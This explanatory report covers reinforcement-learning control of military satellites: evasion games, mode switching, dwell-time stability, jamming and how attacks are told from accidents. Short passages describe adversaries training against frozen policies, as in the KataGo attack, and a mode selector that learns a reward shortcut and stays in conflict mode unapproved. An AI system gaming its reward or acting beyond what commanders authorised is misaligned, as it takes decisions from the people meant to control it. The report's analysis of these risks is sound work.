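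The mouse knows where its goal is but can sense other objects only within 10 metres. The cats know everything, including the mouse's goal. At each step the mouse loses reward in proportion to its distance from the goal, and it gets a bonus for arriving and a penalty for colliding or running out of time. The cats' reward is roughly the reverse. The game penalises collisions but does not block dangerous moves.

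Training starts with a mouse that learns to fly around stationary obstacles. The researchers then freeze it and let two cat policies learn to stop it. Finally they freeze the cats and let the mouse learn again. Left alone, both cats might settle on the same trick, and the mouse would learn to dodge only that. A second training term therefore pushes them apart:

*L* = α(*c* − *D*)²

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how differently the two cats would act in the same situation, and *c* is the target difference, set to 1. The term is smallest when *D* equals *c*. The weight α shrinks to zero during training, so later training concentrates on winning.

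For the final test, Mehlman and Falco programmed two new cats by hand. One tries to collide with the mouse, and the other tries to get between it and its goal. The mouse succeeds if it reaches the goal and returns without coming within 1 metre of a cat. Reaching the goal but not getting back counts as a partial success.

| How the researchers prepared the mouse | Success | Partial success | Failure |
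|---|---|---|---|
| EVADE, their earlier path planner, without learning | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Trained on obstacles only | 7.3% | 34.0% | 58.7% |
| Then trained against one cat policy | 26% | 34% | 40% |
| Or against two cat policies, without the extra term | 36.5% | 28% | 35.5% |
| Or against two cat policies, with the extra term | 48.5% | 22.5% | 29% |

The paper's main finding is that training against more varied opponents produced a better mouse. EVADE's score is limited evidence about planning in general, because the researchers designed it for obstacles that don't chase anyone. Even the best mouse completed its trip in fewer than half the games. That may be respectable against two pursuers with perfect information, but it is too low a success rate for a commander to rely on to protect a satellite.

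### Keeping 20 kilometres away

Mehlman and Falco's next game, in *I Can Hear You Coming* (2025), is closer to the encounters in geostationary orbit that worry military operators. A single cat approaches, and the mouse should stay at least 20 kilometres away without wasting fuel or leaving its place in orbit. Both satellites weigh 2,500 kilograms. The mouse has to start moving early because its thrust is at most 1 newton on each axis, so an hour of full thrust along one axis changes its speed by only about 1.4 metres per second.

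The mouse has no sensor that can detect the cat. Sixty satellites in low orbit pick up the cat's radio transmissions and compare arrival times to work out where it is. With 60 receivers, the typical error is about 5 kilometres in one direction, 2 in another and 38 in the third, mostly because of rare but enormous outliers. With 100 receivers, the error would fall below 250 metres in every direction. Mehlman and Falco consider a network that large unrealistic, although commercial networks in low orbit are already far larger. The scheme also works only if the cat transmits.

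From its own position and speed, its current destination and the last few estimates of the cat's position, the network chooses where to move next. A conventional controller converts this into thrust. The reward at each step is:

*r* = 1 − *c*₁*d* − *c*₂*f* if the cat is more than 20 kilometres away, and 0 otherwise

Here *d* is the mouse's distance from its original place, *f* is the fuel used since the last step, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ set how much each matters. In training, the cat had no engine and drifted past on a different path each time. The researchers gradually increased the error in the position estimates as the network improved.

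During tests, a further rule let the network choose a move only when the cat was probably close. At middle distances the mouse waited, and when the cat was probably far away the mouse went home. The paper calls this constrained reinforcement learning, but the constraint doesn't guarantee a minimum distance between the two, because it doesn't limit the network's choice of moves when the cat is near.

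Mehlman and Falco tested the network on two real approaches by Russian Luch satellites, which came within 8.2 kilometres of Intelsat 37e in October 2022 and within 4.5 kilometres of Eutelsat Konnect VHTS in January 2024. They compared the network with a single burn of the kind operators use to avoid debris, and with a search that picks the best-looking position at each step. They report total reward but not success rates.

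| Method | Luch and Intelsat 37e | Luch-2 and Eutelsat Konnect VHTS |
|---|---|---|
| Single burn | 135 ± 31 | 143 ± 24 |
| Step-by-step search | 807 ± 23 | 568 ± 35 |
| Network | 821 ± 33 | 610 ± 38 |

The network outperformed the search by about 2 percent in one case and 7 percent in the other. It spent less time near the cat and used less fuel, but strayed further from its place on average. Its results also varied more between runs than the search's, although Mehlman and Falco report the opposite.

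The single burn used the least fuel and kept the mouse near the cat for the least time. It scored very badly because it let the mouse drift away from its place in orbit, and the simulation stopped once the mouse was more than 50 kilometres off. A commander who cared only about getting away would still have preferred it. The ranking therefore depends on the reward, and choosing the reward is partly a military decision about how much a satellite's service is worth compared with its safety.

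The real tracking data make the test more realistic in one respect, because the cat followed paths that actual satellites had flown, whereas the neural network had been trained only with drifting objects. But the paths were recordings, so the cat did not react when the mouse moved away. The tracking network had also updated each position only once or a few times a day. Mehlman and Falco calculated the positions in between, which smoothed over the jumps that real manoeuvres had left in the data. They also had no recordings of the Luch satellites' radio signals, so they simulated the position errors with a formula for the best accuracy that any method of locating a satellite by its radio signals could achieve.

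The test shows that the network can keep its distance from a visitor on a realistic path. The paper gives no evidence on whether the network could escape a visitor that follows it.

### An opponent who studies the policy

Training rewards a policy for doing well on average. If π is the mouse's policy, *k* is a cat's tactic, *p*(*k*) is how often that tactic appears in training and *R* is the resulting reward, training adjusts π to increase the sum of *p*(*k*)*R*(π, *k*) over all the tactics. An opponent who knows the policy will instead look for the tactic that makes *R*(π, *k*) smallest, however rarely it appeared in training.

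The gap between the two can be huge. Suppose a mouse always escapes from nine of a cat's ten tactics and always loses to the tenth. It escapes 90 percent of the time if the cat chooses at random, but never if the cat has tried all ten and uses the one that works. The same policy would therefore look excellent in a test with random tactics.

Finding a weakness in a learned policy can be easier than training the policy, because once engineers freeze and install it, an opponent can treat the satellite as a fixed part of the environment and train against it. *Satellite Chasers* did part of this by training its cats against a frozen mouse, but Mehlman and Falco did not retrain the cats after the mouse had improved. The 48.5 percent success rate therefore measures performance against two hand-written tactics. A tougher test would freeze the finished mouse, train new cats against it until they stopped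 improving, and report the remaining success rate.

Researchers have run this kind of test in the board game Go, training a program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, which plays better than any human. The attacker won almost all its games against KataGo, although amateurs could beat it. It had learned to steer KataGo into unusual positions that KataGo misjudged. Researchers later trained Go programs to resist the attack, but newly trained attackers still beat them.

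Some differences between satellites and Go programs hinder an attacker, and others help. An attacker can't play millions of games against a real satellite, and has to work with limited fuel and an imperfect simulator. But the attacker can watch how the satellite responds to close passes over months or years, and those passes can look like routine inspection. Real attacks are rare, so the owner can't easily discover the weakness from experience. A policy that moves partly at random, like the one in the 2025 game, is harder to predict, but an opponent can still train against its typical behaviour.

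### What hardware could this control?

A learned policy can point or move a satellite regardless of what the satellite carries. A policy that aims a camera can also aim an antenna, and one that keeps a satellite away from its neighbour could be trained with a different reward to approach it. The satellites that the US military has in orbit or on order are therefore relevant here.

Satellites built to manoeuvre are the closest match. Aviation Week's *USSF Orbital Warfare Delta Testing Maneuverable Satellite* (2026) reports that the Space Force has launched a prototype to train for offensive and defensive activity in orbit. In August 2026 General Whiting said that the military needed destructive weapons as well as jammers. According to Breaking Defense (2026), his command's top priorities for fiscal years 2029 to 2033 are "integrated space fires" and ways to counter large groups of satellites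 in low orbit.

The United States already has weapons in orbit. Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force secretary reveals deployment of on-orbit space control weapons*, reports that the secretary, Meink, wouldn't say what type they were, how many there were, when they were launched or whether anyone had tested them. He argued that details would weaken deterrence. Outlook India's *US Air Force Admits Deploying Weapons In Orbit To Deter Rivals* adds that the Space Force uses "space control" to cover both physical attack and methods such as interference, for offence and defence. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation thought the weapon could be a jammer, because the United States has generally avoided attacks that create debris. Clayton Swope of the Center for Strategic and International Studies doubted that such a vague announcement could deter anyone, because China and Russia would need some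 idea of how destructive the weapon is and what would trigger its use.

Neither account links the weapons to learned control, but because of secrecy, this is only weak evidence that they don't use it. According to the U.S. Space Force, Meink said in the same speech that the Air Force and Space Force must defeat "AI-enabled threats", though the phrase refers to opponents' technology.

The closest public link between autonomy software and space combat is commercial. Military Embedded Systems reports that Shield AI and Sedaro intend their partnership to support proximity operations, coordinated swarms and "defensive counter-space missions", which protect satellites from attack. An adviser from AFRL's Space Control Branch also praised the companies' August test in Shield AI's announcement. These are signs of interest from people who work on space combat, but the satellite's tasks in the test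 were taking pictures and managing its battery.

### The evidence for each task

| Task | In orbit | In simulation | Main gap in the public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing | Networks turned InnoCube in 2025 and AFRL's CubeSat in a flight announced in 2026 | Many studies, including some with failed wheels | A monitor taking over from a failing network; deliberate interference |
| Manoeuvring with thrusters | None of these flights tested it | STARS trained networks for inspection and docking; both cat-and-mouse games used simulated thrust | Whether the skill survives the move from simulator to satellite |
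| Evasion | None of these flights tested it | 48.5% success against two hand-written pursuers; slightly more reward than a step-by-step search against recorded tracks | A real opponent that reacts, or one that has trained against the finished policy |
| Use of force | The United States says it has weapons in orbit, with no public link to learned control | Neither evasion paper gave the mouse a weapon | Any public test of a learned policy that selects or attacks a target in orbit |

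## How could it be switched between modes?

In the formula *a* = π*ₘ*(*o*), switching means changing *m*. This can be as simple as loading another file, which InnoCube can already do on command. The value of *m* can be set by a person, a list of written rules, a set of weights fed into the network, or another network. The evidence on how each of these would switch learned policies comes from simulators, laboratories and design papers.

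### A person picks the policy

AFRL's STARS programme is the best-documented case. Before a mission, engineers train several networks for the same task with different priorities, for example one that saves fuel and one that is more aggressive. "Aggressive" presumably means using fuel more freely during the inspection, since the task does not involve attacking. Hobbs and colleagues describe a prototype interface in which an operator enters a preference, such as saving time or fuel. The interface then displays the paths that several algorithms would probably fly, and the operator picks one or enters a plan by hand.

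After that, the operator has few ways to direct the network. An operator who dislikes its behaviour can override it with scripted commands, switch to a different network, or change the safety monitor's limits and priorities. Hobbs and colleagues found that humans can direct the monitor more than the network, because each of the monitor's settings has a plain meaning.

The team has connected the interface to a laboratory where small drones fly as if they were satellites, and a message from the interface can switch the drones to a different controlling network during a flight. The team left studies with experienced operators for later, so nobody knows yet how well people choose between networks under pressure.

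In this design the operator chooses which network to use. Engineers have to test each network alone, then each handover between networks. Three networks have six possible handovers and five have 20, so the work grows quickly but stays manageable. The design fails when the operator chooses badly or too late. Petrel's operators may have to wait for the next contact before they can choose.

### Written rules pick the policy

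A rule can make the choice while the satellite is out of contact. *An Architecture for Trusted Long-Duration Satellite Autonomy*, by Ludwig, Tuohy and colleagues, proposes such a system for faults, called LASSO. Two of its designers work at the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). A table on board would link each possible fault to its symptoms and to the policies that could help. If a reaction wheel develops too much friction, for example, the satellite could use a backup wheel or take only pictures that need gentler turns. The software picks the policy with the highest priority number. The software could then load a planning network trained for that situation, or give a single network the active policy as an input.

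The people who write the table decide how the satellite will respond, months or years before the event. Ludwig and colleagues allow only actions that are reversible or have small, well-understood effects, which excludes, for example, switching permanently to a backup wheel. The same limit would suit responses to threats, since it would let a satellite close a shutter but not fire a weapon.

The part of LASSO that would choose a policy is only a design so far. The team tested two programs for detecting the fault that would trigger it, using simulated data from 50 normal orbits and three with a sticky wheel. One program found the fault in all three cases, and the other missed it. Three cases are very few, but the result shows how much a switching rule depends on its fault detector.

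A rule-based selector is the easiest kind to check. Cancro describes software that draws a spacecraft's rules as a diagram of states and searches it exhaustively for a case that breaks a requirement. In early trials it checked up to one requirement per second, while people needed about 14 hours of work for each. The search becomes impractical for large models, and it covers only what engineers put into the model. A selector with three modes and a dozen conditions should be small enough to search this way. It will still fail in situations its designers didn't foresee, and against an opponent who has worked out the thresholds at which it switches modes.

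### One policy with adjustable goals

Instead of storing several networks, engineers can train one that receives its priorities as an extra input. The STARS team studied this approach, and Cannon, Gresavage and colleagues (2024), in *Stacked Universal Successor Feature Approximators for Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, report the results. They split the reward *r* into separate goals, φ₁, φ₂ and so on, such as inspecting the other satellite or saving fuel, and give each a weight:

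*r* = *w*₁φ₁ + *w*₂φ₂ + …

For each goal, a separate network learns to predict ψ, the total of φ that the satellite can expect to collect from now on, with later amounts counting for less. The value of an action is then:

*Q* = *w*₁ψ₁ + *w*₂ψ₂ + …

When the operator changes the weights, the value of every action changes immediately, without retraining. Another network, which chooses the action, also takes the weights as input. It trains on the current weights and random variations around them.

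Suppose Petrel has two options and three goals. The numbers are invented, and the fuel column is negative because using fuel counts against an option.

| Option | Images | Distance kept | Fuel | Value with peace weights (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) | Value with conflict weights (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay and take pictures | 10 | 2 | −1 | 7.0 | 3.3 |
| Move away | 3 | 9 | −4 | 2.2 | 6.5 |

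Petrel stays where it is with the peace weights and moves with the conflict weights. If an operator gradually shifts the weights from one set to the other, the behaviour doesn't visibly change until they are 60 percent of the way there, and then it switches abruptly. An operator therefore can't assume that a small adjustment to the weights will have a small effect.

Whoever sets the weights makes the decision to switch, but may not know what behaviour a given set will produce. Testing is harder than with separate networks because there is no short list of policies to check. Three weights that add up to 1 have 66 combinations in steps of 0.1, and five weights have 1,001. A network can also fail when the weights are far from those it was trained on.

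Cannon and colleagues report that, in the simulated inspection task, their method used up to 18 times less fuel than a standard learning method when both trained alongside a safety monitor. But its performance was uneven. After 7.5 million training steps, the total change in speed, a proxy for fuel use, averaged 12.3 with a standard deviation of 6.2. After 10 million steps, it averaged 29.5 with a standard deviation of 41.9, and the inspections were slightly worse.

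Hobbs and colleagues had hoped to let operators reweight the goals during a mission, but they decided the method was not mature enough for the interface and offered a choice of pretrained networks instead. That seems the better option for a military satellite anyway, because a commander can approve a named policy with a test record more easily than a point on a sliding scale.

### A learned policy picks among others

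In hierarchical reinforcement learning, an upper policy chooses what to do next and a lower one carries it out. The STARS team trained a version for satellites that inspect another spacecraft, in which the upper policy chose the next waypoint and the lower one flew the satellite there. In a case with three inspectors and 20 inspection points, this split made a collision practically certain when two waypoints were less than 250 metres apart and another inspector's path probably crossed the route between them.

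The planner that Ludwig and colleagues trained for LASSO is closer to a mode selector. Its network chooses among four activities: charging the battery, slowing the reaction wheels, sending data to the ground and photographing a strip of land. Conventional software then points the satellite. In simulation, the trained planner earned about 0.7 points per strip, against 0.5 for random choices. It also learned to avoid long strips, which took more time for the same points because the reward depended only on a strip's priority.

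A selector trained to choose between peace, crisis and conflict modes could learn a similar shortcut, staying in conflict mode if its reward weighted survival heavily and its simulator left out alarmed neighbours. The engineers who designed the reward would then have unintentionally made a decision that no commander had made. Testing has to cover the selector together with all the policies below it, because updating one of them can change which mode is best.

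In *Agentic AI*, Armagno and Crider (2026), two retired Space Force generals, go considerably further. They propose putting agentic AI, software that pursues goals and makes decisions independently, on satellites as well as in ground command systems. Each satellite could analyse its surroundings, detect threats, coordinate manoeuvres with its neighbours and carry out orders. They argue that constellations will soon be too complex for human operators, that milliseconds can determine whether a mission succeeds, and that China will field such systems first unless the United States spends more.

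Their opinion piece also says people must keep the final decision in the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. It doesn't explain how a person could make that decision in milliseconds, or which limits would apply to an agent that has lost contact. The argument about constellation size is stronger than the one about speed, because hundreds of satellites would produce too many routine decisions for a small crew even if none were urgent.

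The Space Force's own projects are more modest. Several of the eight finalists in its autumn 2026 competition, which offers up to $12 million, use AI agents, according to ExecutiveGov. One would have agents invent tactics in a simulator, and another would schedule rocket launches.

### Switching back and forth

Whatever sets the mode, the switch can fail. Suppose Petrel enters its crisis mode when another spacecraft comes within 50 kilometres, and its sensors measure the distance with an error of up to 2 kilometres. If the other spacecraft stays at about 50 kilometres, the measurements fall on both sides of the limit and Petrel keeps changing mode. Each change may turn the radar, interrupt a transmission or start a manoeuvre that the next change cancels.

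The standard remedy is hysteresis, which means setting different limits for entering and leaving a mode. A thermostat works this way so that the heating doesn't switch on and off every few seconds. Petrel might enter crisis mode when the visitor comes within 50 kilometres and leave it only when the visitor is more than 70 kilometres away. A 2-kilometre error then can't cause repeated switching. The drawback is that distance alone no longer determines the mode. At 60 kilometres Petrel could be in either mode, so its operators need to know what happened earlier.

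Hysteresis also works when the selector compares scores. Hespanha and Morse (1999), in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, analyse a supervisor that gives each of several controllers a penalty, π, based on how badly its model has recently predicted the system's behaviour. (This π has nothing to do with the policy π.) The supervisor changes from the current controller *c* to another, *q*, only if:

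(1 + *h*)π*q* ≤ π*c*

With *h* = 0.5, the new controller's penalty must be at least a third lower than the current one's. Hespanha and Morse prove that a large enough *h* keeps switching slow on average despite noise of limited size. The guarantee weakens with more controllers, which is a reason to keep the number of modes small. The proof also assumes that one of the models fits the system, but an opponent who changes tactics may not fit any of them.

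An opponent can also defeat hysteresis by moving back and forth between 45 and 75 kilometres. A minimum dwell time limits the damage by making the satellite stay in each mode for a set time, even if the mode turns out to be wrong. Hespanha and Morse warn that in some nonlinear systems the error can grow without limit before that time is up. For threats, the waiting time should probably depend on the direction of the switch. Petrel could enter a protective mode at once and leave it only after several quiet hours.

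### How long should a satellite stay in a mode?

Switching between two controllers can make a satellite unstable even if each would keep it stable on its own. Each controller may briefly push the satellite off course before bringing it back, and badly timed switches can replace each controller before it makes that correction, so the errors build up.

Control theorists work out a safe pace with an energy function, *V*, which is zero when the satellite is in its target state and grows with its distance from it. Each mode has its own function. While mode *i* is active, its energy must shrink at a rate of at least λ:

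*Vᵢ*(*t*) ≤ *Vᵢ*(0) exp(−λ*t*)

At the moment of a switch, the satellite hasn't moved, but the new mode measures its state differently. A rotation that one controller can easily stop may be a serious problem for another. The energy can therefore jump, by a factor of at most μ:

*Vⱼ* ≤ μ*Vᵢ*

After one switch and *T* seconds in the new mode, the energy is at most μ exp(−λ*T*) times what it was before. This factor is less than 1 if *T* is greater than (ln μ)/λ, which is about 139 seconds for a jump factor μ of 4 and a decay rate λ of 0.01 per second. If the satellite switches every 200 seconds, ten switches reduce the energy to at most 0.2 percent of its original value. If it switches every 60 seconds, the upper limit after ten switches is about 2,600 times the original energy, so the calculation no longer guarantees that the energy falls.

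The switches don't have to be evenly spaced. The average dwell-time condition limits the number of switches, *N*, in any period of *t* seconds:

*N* ≤ *N*₀ + *t*/τ, with τ > ln μ/λ

Here τ is the average dwell time and *N*₀ is an allowance for bursts. In the example, the satellite may switch several times within a minute as long as its average dwell time stays above 139 seconds in the long run. Once a burst has used up the allowance, further switches have to be at least τ apart (Kundu and Chatterjee, *Stabilizing switching signals*, 2017). The allowance builds up again during quiet periods. With *N*₀ = 3, a burst can temporarily raise the energy limit to 4³, or 64, times what it would be without the allowance. The satellite will eventually settle, but the condition doesn't ensure that it stays within its safety limits before then.

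The condition also makes several assumptions:

- Every mode is stable when used alone, and engineers know an energy function that proves it.
- The same λ and μ hold for all modes, which in practice means the slowest decay and the largest jump.
- All modes steer towards the same target state.
- Nothing outside the system disturbs it.

The shared target is the hardest assumption to meet here. Petrel's radar follows the imaging schedule in peace and watches a neighbour in a crisis, so the two modes aim for different orientations. The theorem fits a simpler case, such as switching between a gentle and a forceful controller that turn the satellite to the same direction. Finding an energy function for a neural network is also difficult. Even where the assumptions hold, the condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a satellite that switches more often than once every 139 seconds may still be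 stable.

Some modes may not be stable at all. A mode that shuts down the reaction wheels, for example, could let the satellite drift. Kundu and Chatterjee give a condition for this case too. If λ*ᵤ* is the rate at which the energy grows in unstable modes and ρ is the largest share of time the satellite may spend in them, apart from a fixed allowance, it must satisfy:

τ > ln μ/(λ(1 − ρ) − λ*ᵤ*ρ)

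With a growth rate of 0.005 per second and a share of 20 percent, the required average rises from 139 to 198 seconds. If the share reaches two-thirds, the formula gives no safe pace.

Stability will rarely limit how often a satellite switches between threat-based modes, because a crisis lasts for days and the satellite has other reasons not to switch every few minutes. The stability condition matters more for run time assurance. In one common version, the monitor passes on the network's commands while the predicted path is safe and otherwise switches to a backup controller. The backup moves the satellite away from the safety limit, the network resumes control and steers back towards it, and the two can alternate many times a minute.

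### Entering a mode from the wrong state

A policy learns from the situations in which its training runs start. Suppose engineers always started the training runs for Petrel's conflict policy with the satellite steady and its battery full. The real switch might come halfway through a turn, with the battery low and the wheels close to their top speed. A switch can therefore cause distribution shift within a second, putting the new policy in conditions it wasn't trained on, even if both policies work perfectly in their usual conditions.

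A policy may also lack some of the inputs it needs when it takes over. The InnoCube network uses sensor readings from a second ago as well as current ones. Unless the software supplies those earlier readings at the switch, the network's first commands may be wrong.

Engineers can start training runs from the states in which the other policies leave the satellite. They can also set entry conditions, such as a maximum rotation rate, and let a simple controller steady the satellite until it meets them. Steadying it takes time, though. Some of InnoCube's turns lasted more than a minute. Kundu and Chatterjee's framework allows designers to forbid some switches. For example, Petrel might have to pass through the crisis mode between conflict and peace, which would reduce the number of handovers to test.

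### A constellation in two modes

If Petrel were one of 20 satellites, only some might receive the order to change mode. A satellite in crisis mode would then shorten its transmissions while a neighbour still in peace mode relied on it to relay data. A satellite in conflict mode might also make a large avoidance move into a space that its neighbours expect to be empty.

The satellites can include their current mode in each message and switch together at an agreed time. But if every satellite has to confirm first, an opponent can block the switch by jamming one of them. Without confirmation, the satellites may end up in different modes. A reasonable compromise is to let each satellite start passive protection on its own but require agreement for large manoeuvres, which affect the others.

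Independent switching also makes the group's pattern of modes change more often than any one member's mode. *A Common Framework for Attitude Synchronization of Unit Vectors in Networks* proves that if *N* members of a network switch independently, the average dwell time guaranteed for the network is *N* times shorter than for one member. If each of the 20 satellites switches every 139 seconds on average, the pattern of modes across the constellation can change every 7 seconds, and any software that coordinates the satellites has to handle changes that frequent.

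### When contact is lost

A satellite could switch modes when it loses contact, which it can detect without judging anyone's intentions. But the cause might be jamming, a broken receiver, a fault at the ground station or heavy rain, which weakens some radio frequencies. Petrel is also out of contact for most of every orbit, so the trigger has to be a missed scheduled contact.

The most likely cause of a missed contact depends on how often an opponent is jamming. Suppose Petrel has 2,000 scheduled contacts a year and misses 20 of them for harmless reasons. If an opponent jams one contact a year, about 5 percent of the missed contacts are hostile. If the opponent jams one every day during a war, about 95 percent are. Petrel should therefore give a missed contact little weight in the peace mode and much more in the conflict mode.

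If the satellite misses several contacts in a row, passing weather is a less likely cause, but the cause could still be either jamming or a broken receiver. The satellite can gather more evidence by measuring the noise at its antenna or trying the backup receiver.

When a contact fails, many satellites eventually go into safe mode. This is sensible for a fault on board, but if the cause is jamming, it prolongs the disruption, because recovery can take days or weeks, according to Ludwig and colleagues. A satellite in safe mode may also remain where an attacker expects to find it.

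The Space Review argues that a satellite should have wider authority by default when jamming cuts the link, because autonomy is then "the only option the satellite has". It proposes that the satellite record every decision in a tamper-proof log, which commanders can examine once contact returns. Such a log would help to establish responsibility, but it can't undo a manoeuvre or an attack. This default would also let an opponent put the satellite into its most permissive mode by jamming the link. A thunderstorm over the ground station could trigger the same change.

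Neither default suits every kind of response. A missed contact could allow the satellite to start passive protection at once and, if it also detects an approaching object, to take evasive action within a fuel allowance. A missed contact shouldn't give the satellite new permission to interfere with or attack another spacecraft, because the loss of a link is no evidence of who caused it. Meanwhile, the payload could continue its normal work as long as battery charge and temperatures stay within limits.

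### A conflict mode that doesn't end

Jamming can also block an order to leave a mode. If a ceasefire begins while Petrel is in its conflict mode and out of contact, Petrel will continue to follow wartime limits. Its own protective measures may add to the problem, since a satellite that has changed its receiving frequency may miss the order, and one that is keeping silent may not confirm receipt.

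Vu and Morgansen, in *Stability of Feedback Switched Systems with State and Switching Delays*, study systems in which the switching signal reaches the controller late. Their guarantee of stability for linear systems requires a minimum average dwell time between switches and an upper limit on the delay. The guarantee does not cover an order that an opponent is jamming, because that delay has no upper limit.

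Operators could grant the conflict mode on a timer, for 24 hours or about 15 of Petrel's orbits, and the satellite would leave it unless they renewed it. An opponent could jam the renewal and wait for the protection to expire, so the permissions should end at different times. Any permission to interfere with other spacecraft might last for a single orbit, while the wider limits on evasion could last for days. A computer that restarts should return to the most restrictive mode that still protects the satellite, because the restart may have erased the record of how much time was left.

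## How would it tell an attack from an accident, and what follows from a mistake?

A satellite's sensors mostly measure the satellite itself, including its voltages, temperatures, wheel speeds, rotation and the noise at its antenna. Some satellites also carry cameras or receivers that can track a nearby satellite. No instrument records who caused a reading or why, the facts that distinguish an attack from an accident.

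### One symptom, several causes

Suppose Petrel's computer restarts without warning. A charged particle from the Sun may have changed a bit in its memory, the software may contain a bug, or an intruder may have sent a command. For the first few minutes the data could look the same in all three cases. Other symptoms are just as ambiguous.

| Symptom | Innocent causes | Hostile cause | Evidence that would help |
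|---|---|---|---|
| Computer restarts | Charged particle, software bug | Cyber intrusion | Command logs; restarts on other satellites |
| Navigation signal disappears | Solar radio burst, faulty receiver | Jamming | Whether it returns once Petrel leaves the region |
| Sudden rotation | Debris strike, leaking thruster | A push from another spacecraft | Tracking of nearby objects |
| Star camera goes blind | Direct or reflected sunlight | Laser | Colour and direction of the light |
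| Neighbour comes closer | Inspection, engine failure | Preparation for an attack | Its past behaviour; an explanation from its owner |

Much of the evidence in the last column comes from the ground or other satellites, so a satellite that has lost contact has the least information when its software may have to act alone.

Natural events can also do damage on the scale of an attack. In February 2022 a solar storm heated the upper atmosphere, and the extra drag brought down up to 40 of the 49 Starlink satellites that SpaceX had launched the day before. If the storm had come three weeks later, when Russia invaded Ukraine, some people would probably have suspected an attack until the space-weather data arrived.

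### Learning what is normal

Pattern-of-life monitoring records how a satellite usually behaves and reports departures from that pattern. It works best in geostationary orbit, where satellites must fire their thrusters regularly to stay in place. *Advancing AI Challenges for the United States Department of the Air Force* (Prothmann, Gadepally and colleagues, 2025) compares Horizons 3E, which has electric propulsion and manoeuvres twice a day, with Galaxy 17, which has chemical propulsion and manoeuvres every week or two.

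Experts used to find such patterns largely by hand, which becomes impractical as the number of satellites grows, according to *Learning Satellite Pattern-of-Life Identification* (2024). In 2024 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a competition to automate the work. Programs had to find the moments when a satellite began to drift, adjusted its drift or began to hold its position, and to identify its type of propulsion. The organisers supplied 2,402 histories of six months each, with one position every two hours and labels from experts. They scored the entries with a formula called F₂:

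F₂ = 5*PR*/(4*P* + *R*)

*P* is the share of reported changes that are real, and *R* is the share of real changes that the program finds. The formula gives more weight to misses than to false alarms. A program that finds every change but is wrong in half its reports still scores 0.83, so a program can score well and still raise many false alarms.

The winning team scored 0.95 on the public test and 0.81 on the private one. Real satellites supplied 372 of the 502 histories in the private test, but only 30 of the 1,900 histories outside it. Prothmann and colleagues report that programs trained mostly on simulated satellites struggled with the noisier real data. The data also gave positions only every two hours, in which time a spacecraft approaching at 10 metres per second covers 72 kilometres.

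Even a perfect score would only show that a program could recognise what a satellite did. Kurtenbach, Manly and Metzinger (2025), in *Applying Deep Learning to Anomaly Detection of Russian Satellite Activity*, tried to get closer to detecting intentions by looking for warning signs of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. They trained a separate model for each of 2,544 Russian objects on several years of public orbit data, then looked for unusual values in the six months before the invasion. The rate of anomalies was 176 percent higher than in the six months before that.

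That is a large rise, but we can't tell from one war how often similar rises happen without a war. The rise also had other causes. Russia destroyed one of its own satellites during those months, and the Sun was becoming more active, which changes the orbits of low satellites even when nobody fires a thruster.

Kurtenbach and colleagues also had no list of confirmed preparations for war to check their models against, so they labelled a value as an anomaly if it lay far outside the usual range for that satellite. Their new neural network scored 0.764 out of 1 on these labels, compared with 0.758 for isolation forest, an older and simpler method. The scores measure how well each method reproduced a statistical rule, not whether it could recognise military preparations.

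### What counts as a hostile act?

US forces have written definitions for the judgement such software would have to support. The *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a guide for American military lawyers, defines a hostile act as an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or people and property it has designated. This includes force used directly to obstruct the work of US forces. Hostile intent is the threat of an imminent use of force. "Imminent" need not mean immediate, and the judgement depends on all the facts known at the time.

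The definitions contain no distances, speeds or levels of radio noise. An engineer who makes Petrel enter its crisis mode when a visitor comes within 50 kilometres has therefore chosen a test for danger that the rules don't supply. The standing rules behind the handbook have a section on space operations, but it is classified.

Once the government declares a force hostile, US units may attack it because of its status, without waiting for a hostile act or signs of hostile intent. The software then has to determine whose satellite is nearby, rather than what it is about to do. Tracking records can often identify the owner, but they can't show whether an opponent has taken over a commercial satellite.

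In Afghanistan, Gaston (2017) writes, soldiers misjudged hostile intent and killed civilians who came too close to a checkpoint or convoy, ran away from troops, or were tending irrigation ditches. Approaching and running away could both look like threats. A satellite that moves closer or suddenly leaves its usual place could be misread in the same way, and the operators watching it can't shout a warning or see a face.

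Specialists disagree about how suspicious a close approach should be. In a 2026 thesis, summarised in Air University's research guide *U.S. Space Policy, International Space Law, and Responsible Behavior in Space*, Major Harry Baumeister proposes that US doctrine treat unannounced close approaches by spacecraft with both civil and military uses as nearing or crossing the threshold of an "armed attack". Jenkins, in *Maneuvering Towards Safe and Responsible Rendezvous and Proximity Operations in Space*, argues that making close approaches routine would help states understand each other's intentions.

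### Fifty experts and five scenarios

In January 2026 the Mitchell Institute, a US research organisation that promotes air and space power, held a two-day workshop to test how specialists make these judgements. The participants were 25 people from government and the military, 21 from industry and six officers from other countries (Galbreath, Reeves and Pumroy 2026, *Space Superiority Through the Spectrum of Conflict*). The organisers wanted to know whether there is a tipping point between competition and conflict, since the United States acknowledges jamming, laser and cyber attacks on its satellites but hasn't called them a conflict.

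Four teams, each responsible for a different region, worked through five sets of events over 180 simulated days. They placed each set on a spectrum from peaceful competition to full conflict. All the teams received the same first and last events, and each had its own events in between.

| Day | Events | How the participants judged them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A European commercial satellite fails as two Chinese satellites approach, and one of them tows it away on a live stream | An escalation, though views of existing US–Chinese relations varied considerably |
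| 45 | Jamming, lasers and cyberattacks in several regions | Much more serious if opponents were working together; Russian actions seemed more provocative than those of other states |
| 60 | Debris from a Chinese missile test kills an astronaut; Russian jamming leads to an air collision with 438 deaths; Iran attacks a US base; explosions cut off Cape Canaveral | The brink of conflict, but no automatic military response; accidental deaths were less provocative than deliberate ones |
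| 90 | Invasions or missile strikes, most of them combined with attacks on satellites | Clearly conflict |
| 180 | An unidentified state explodes a nuclear weapon in low orbit | A further escalation if traced to a state, but less so than physical attacks on the United States |

The clearest red lines on day 90 were all events on the ground: an invasion of Taiwan, an attack on a NATO member, strikes on US territory and ground operations against US troops. Most satellites have no sensor that could detect any of these. The participants' other main considerations were who had acted, whether they had intended the harm, and whether several opponents were cooperating. A mode selector that relied only on the satellite's own sensors would lack most of the information these experts used.

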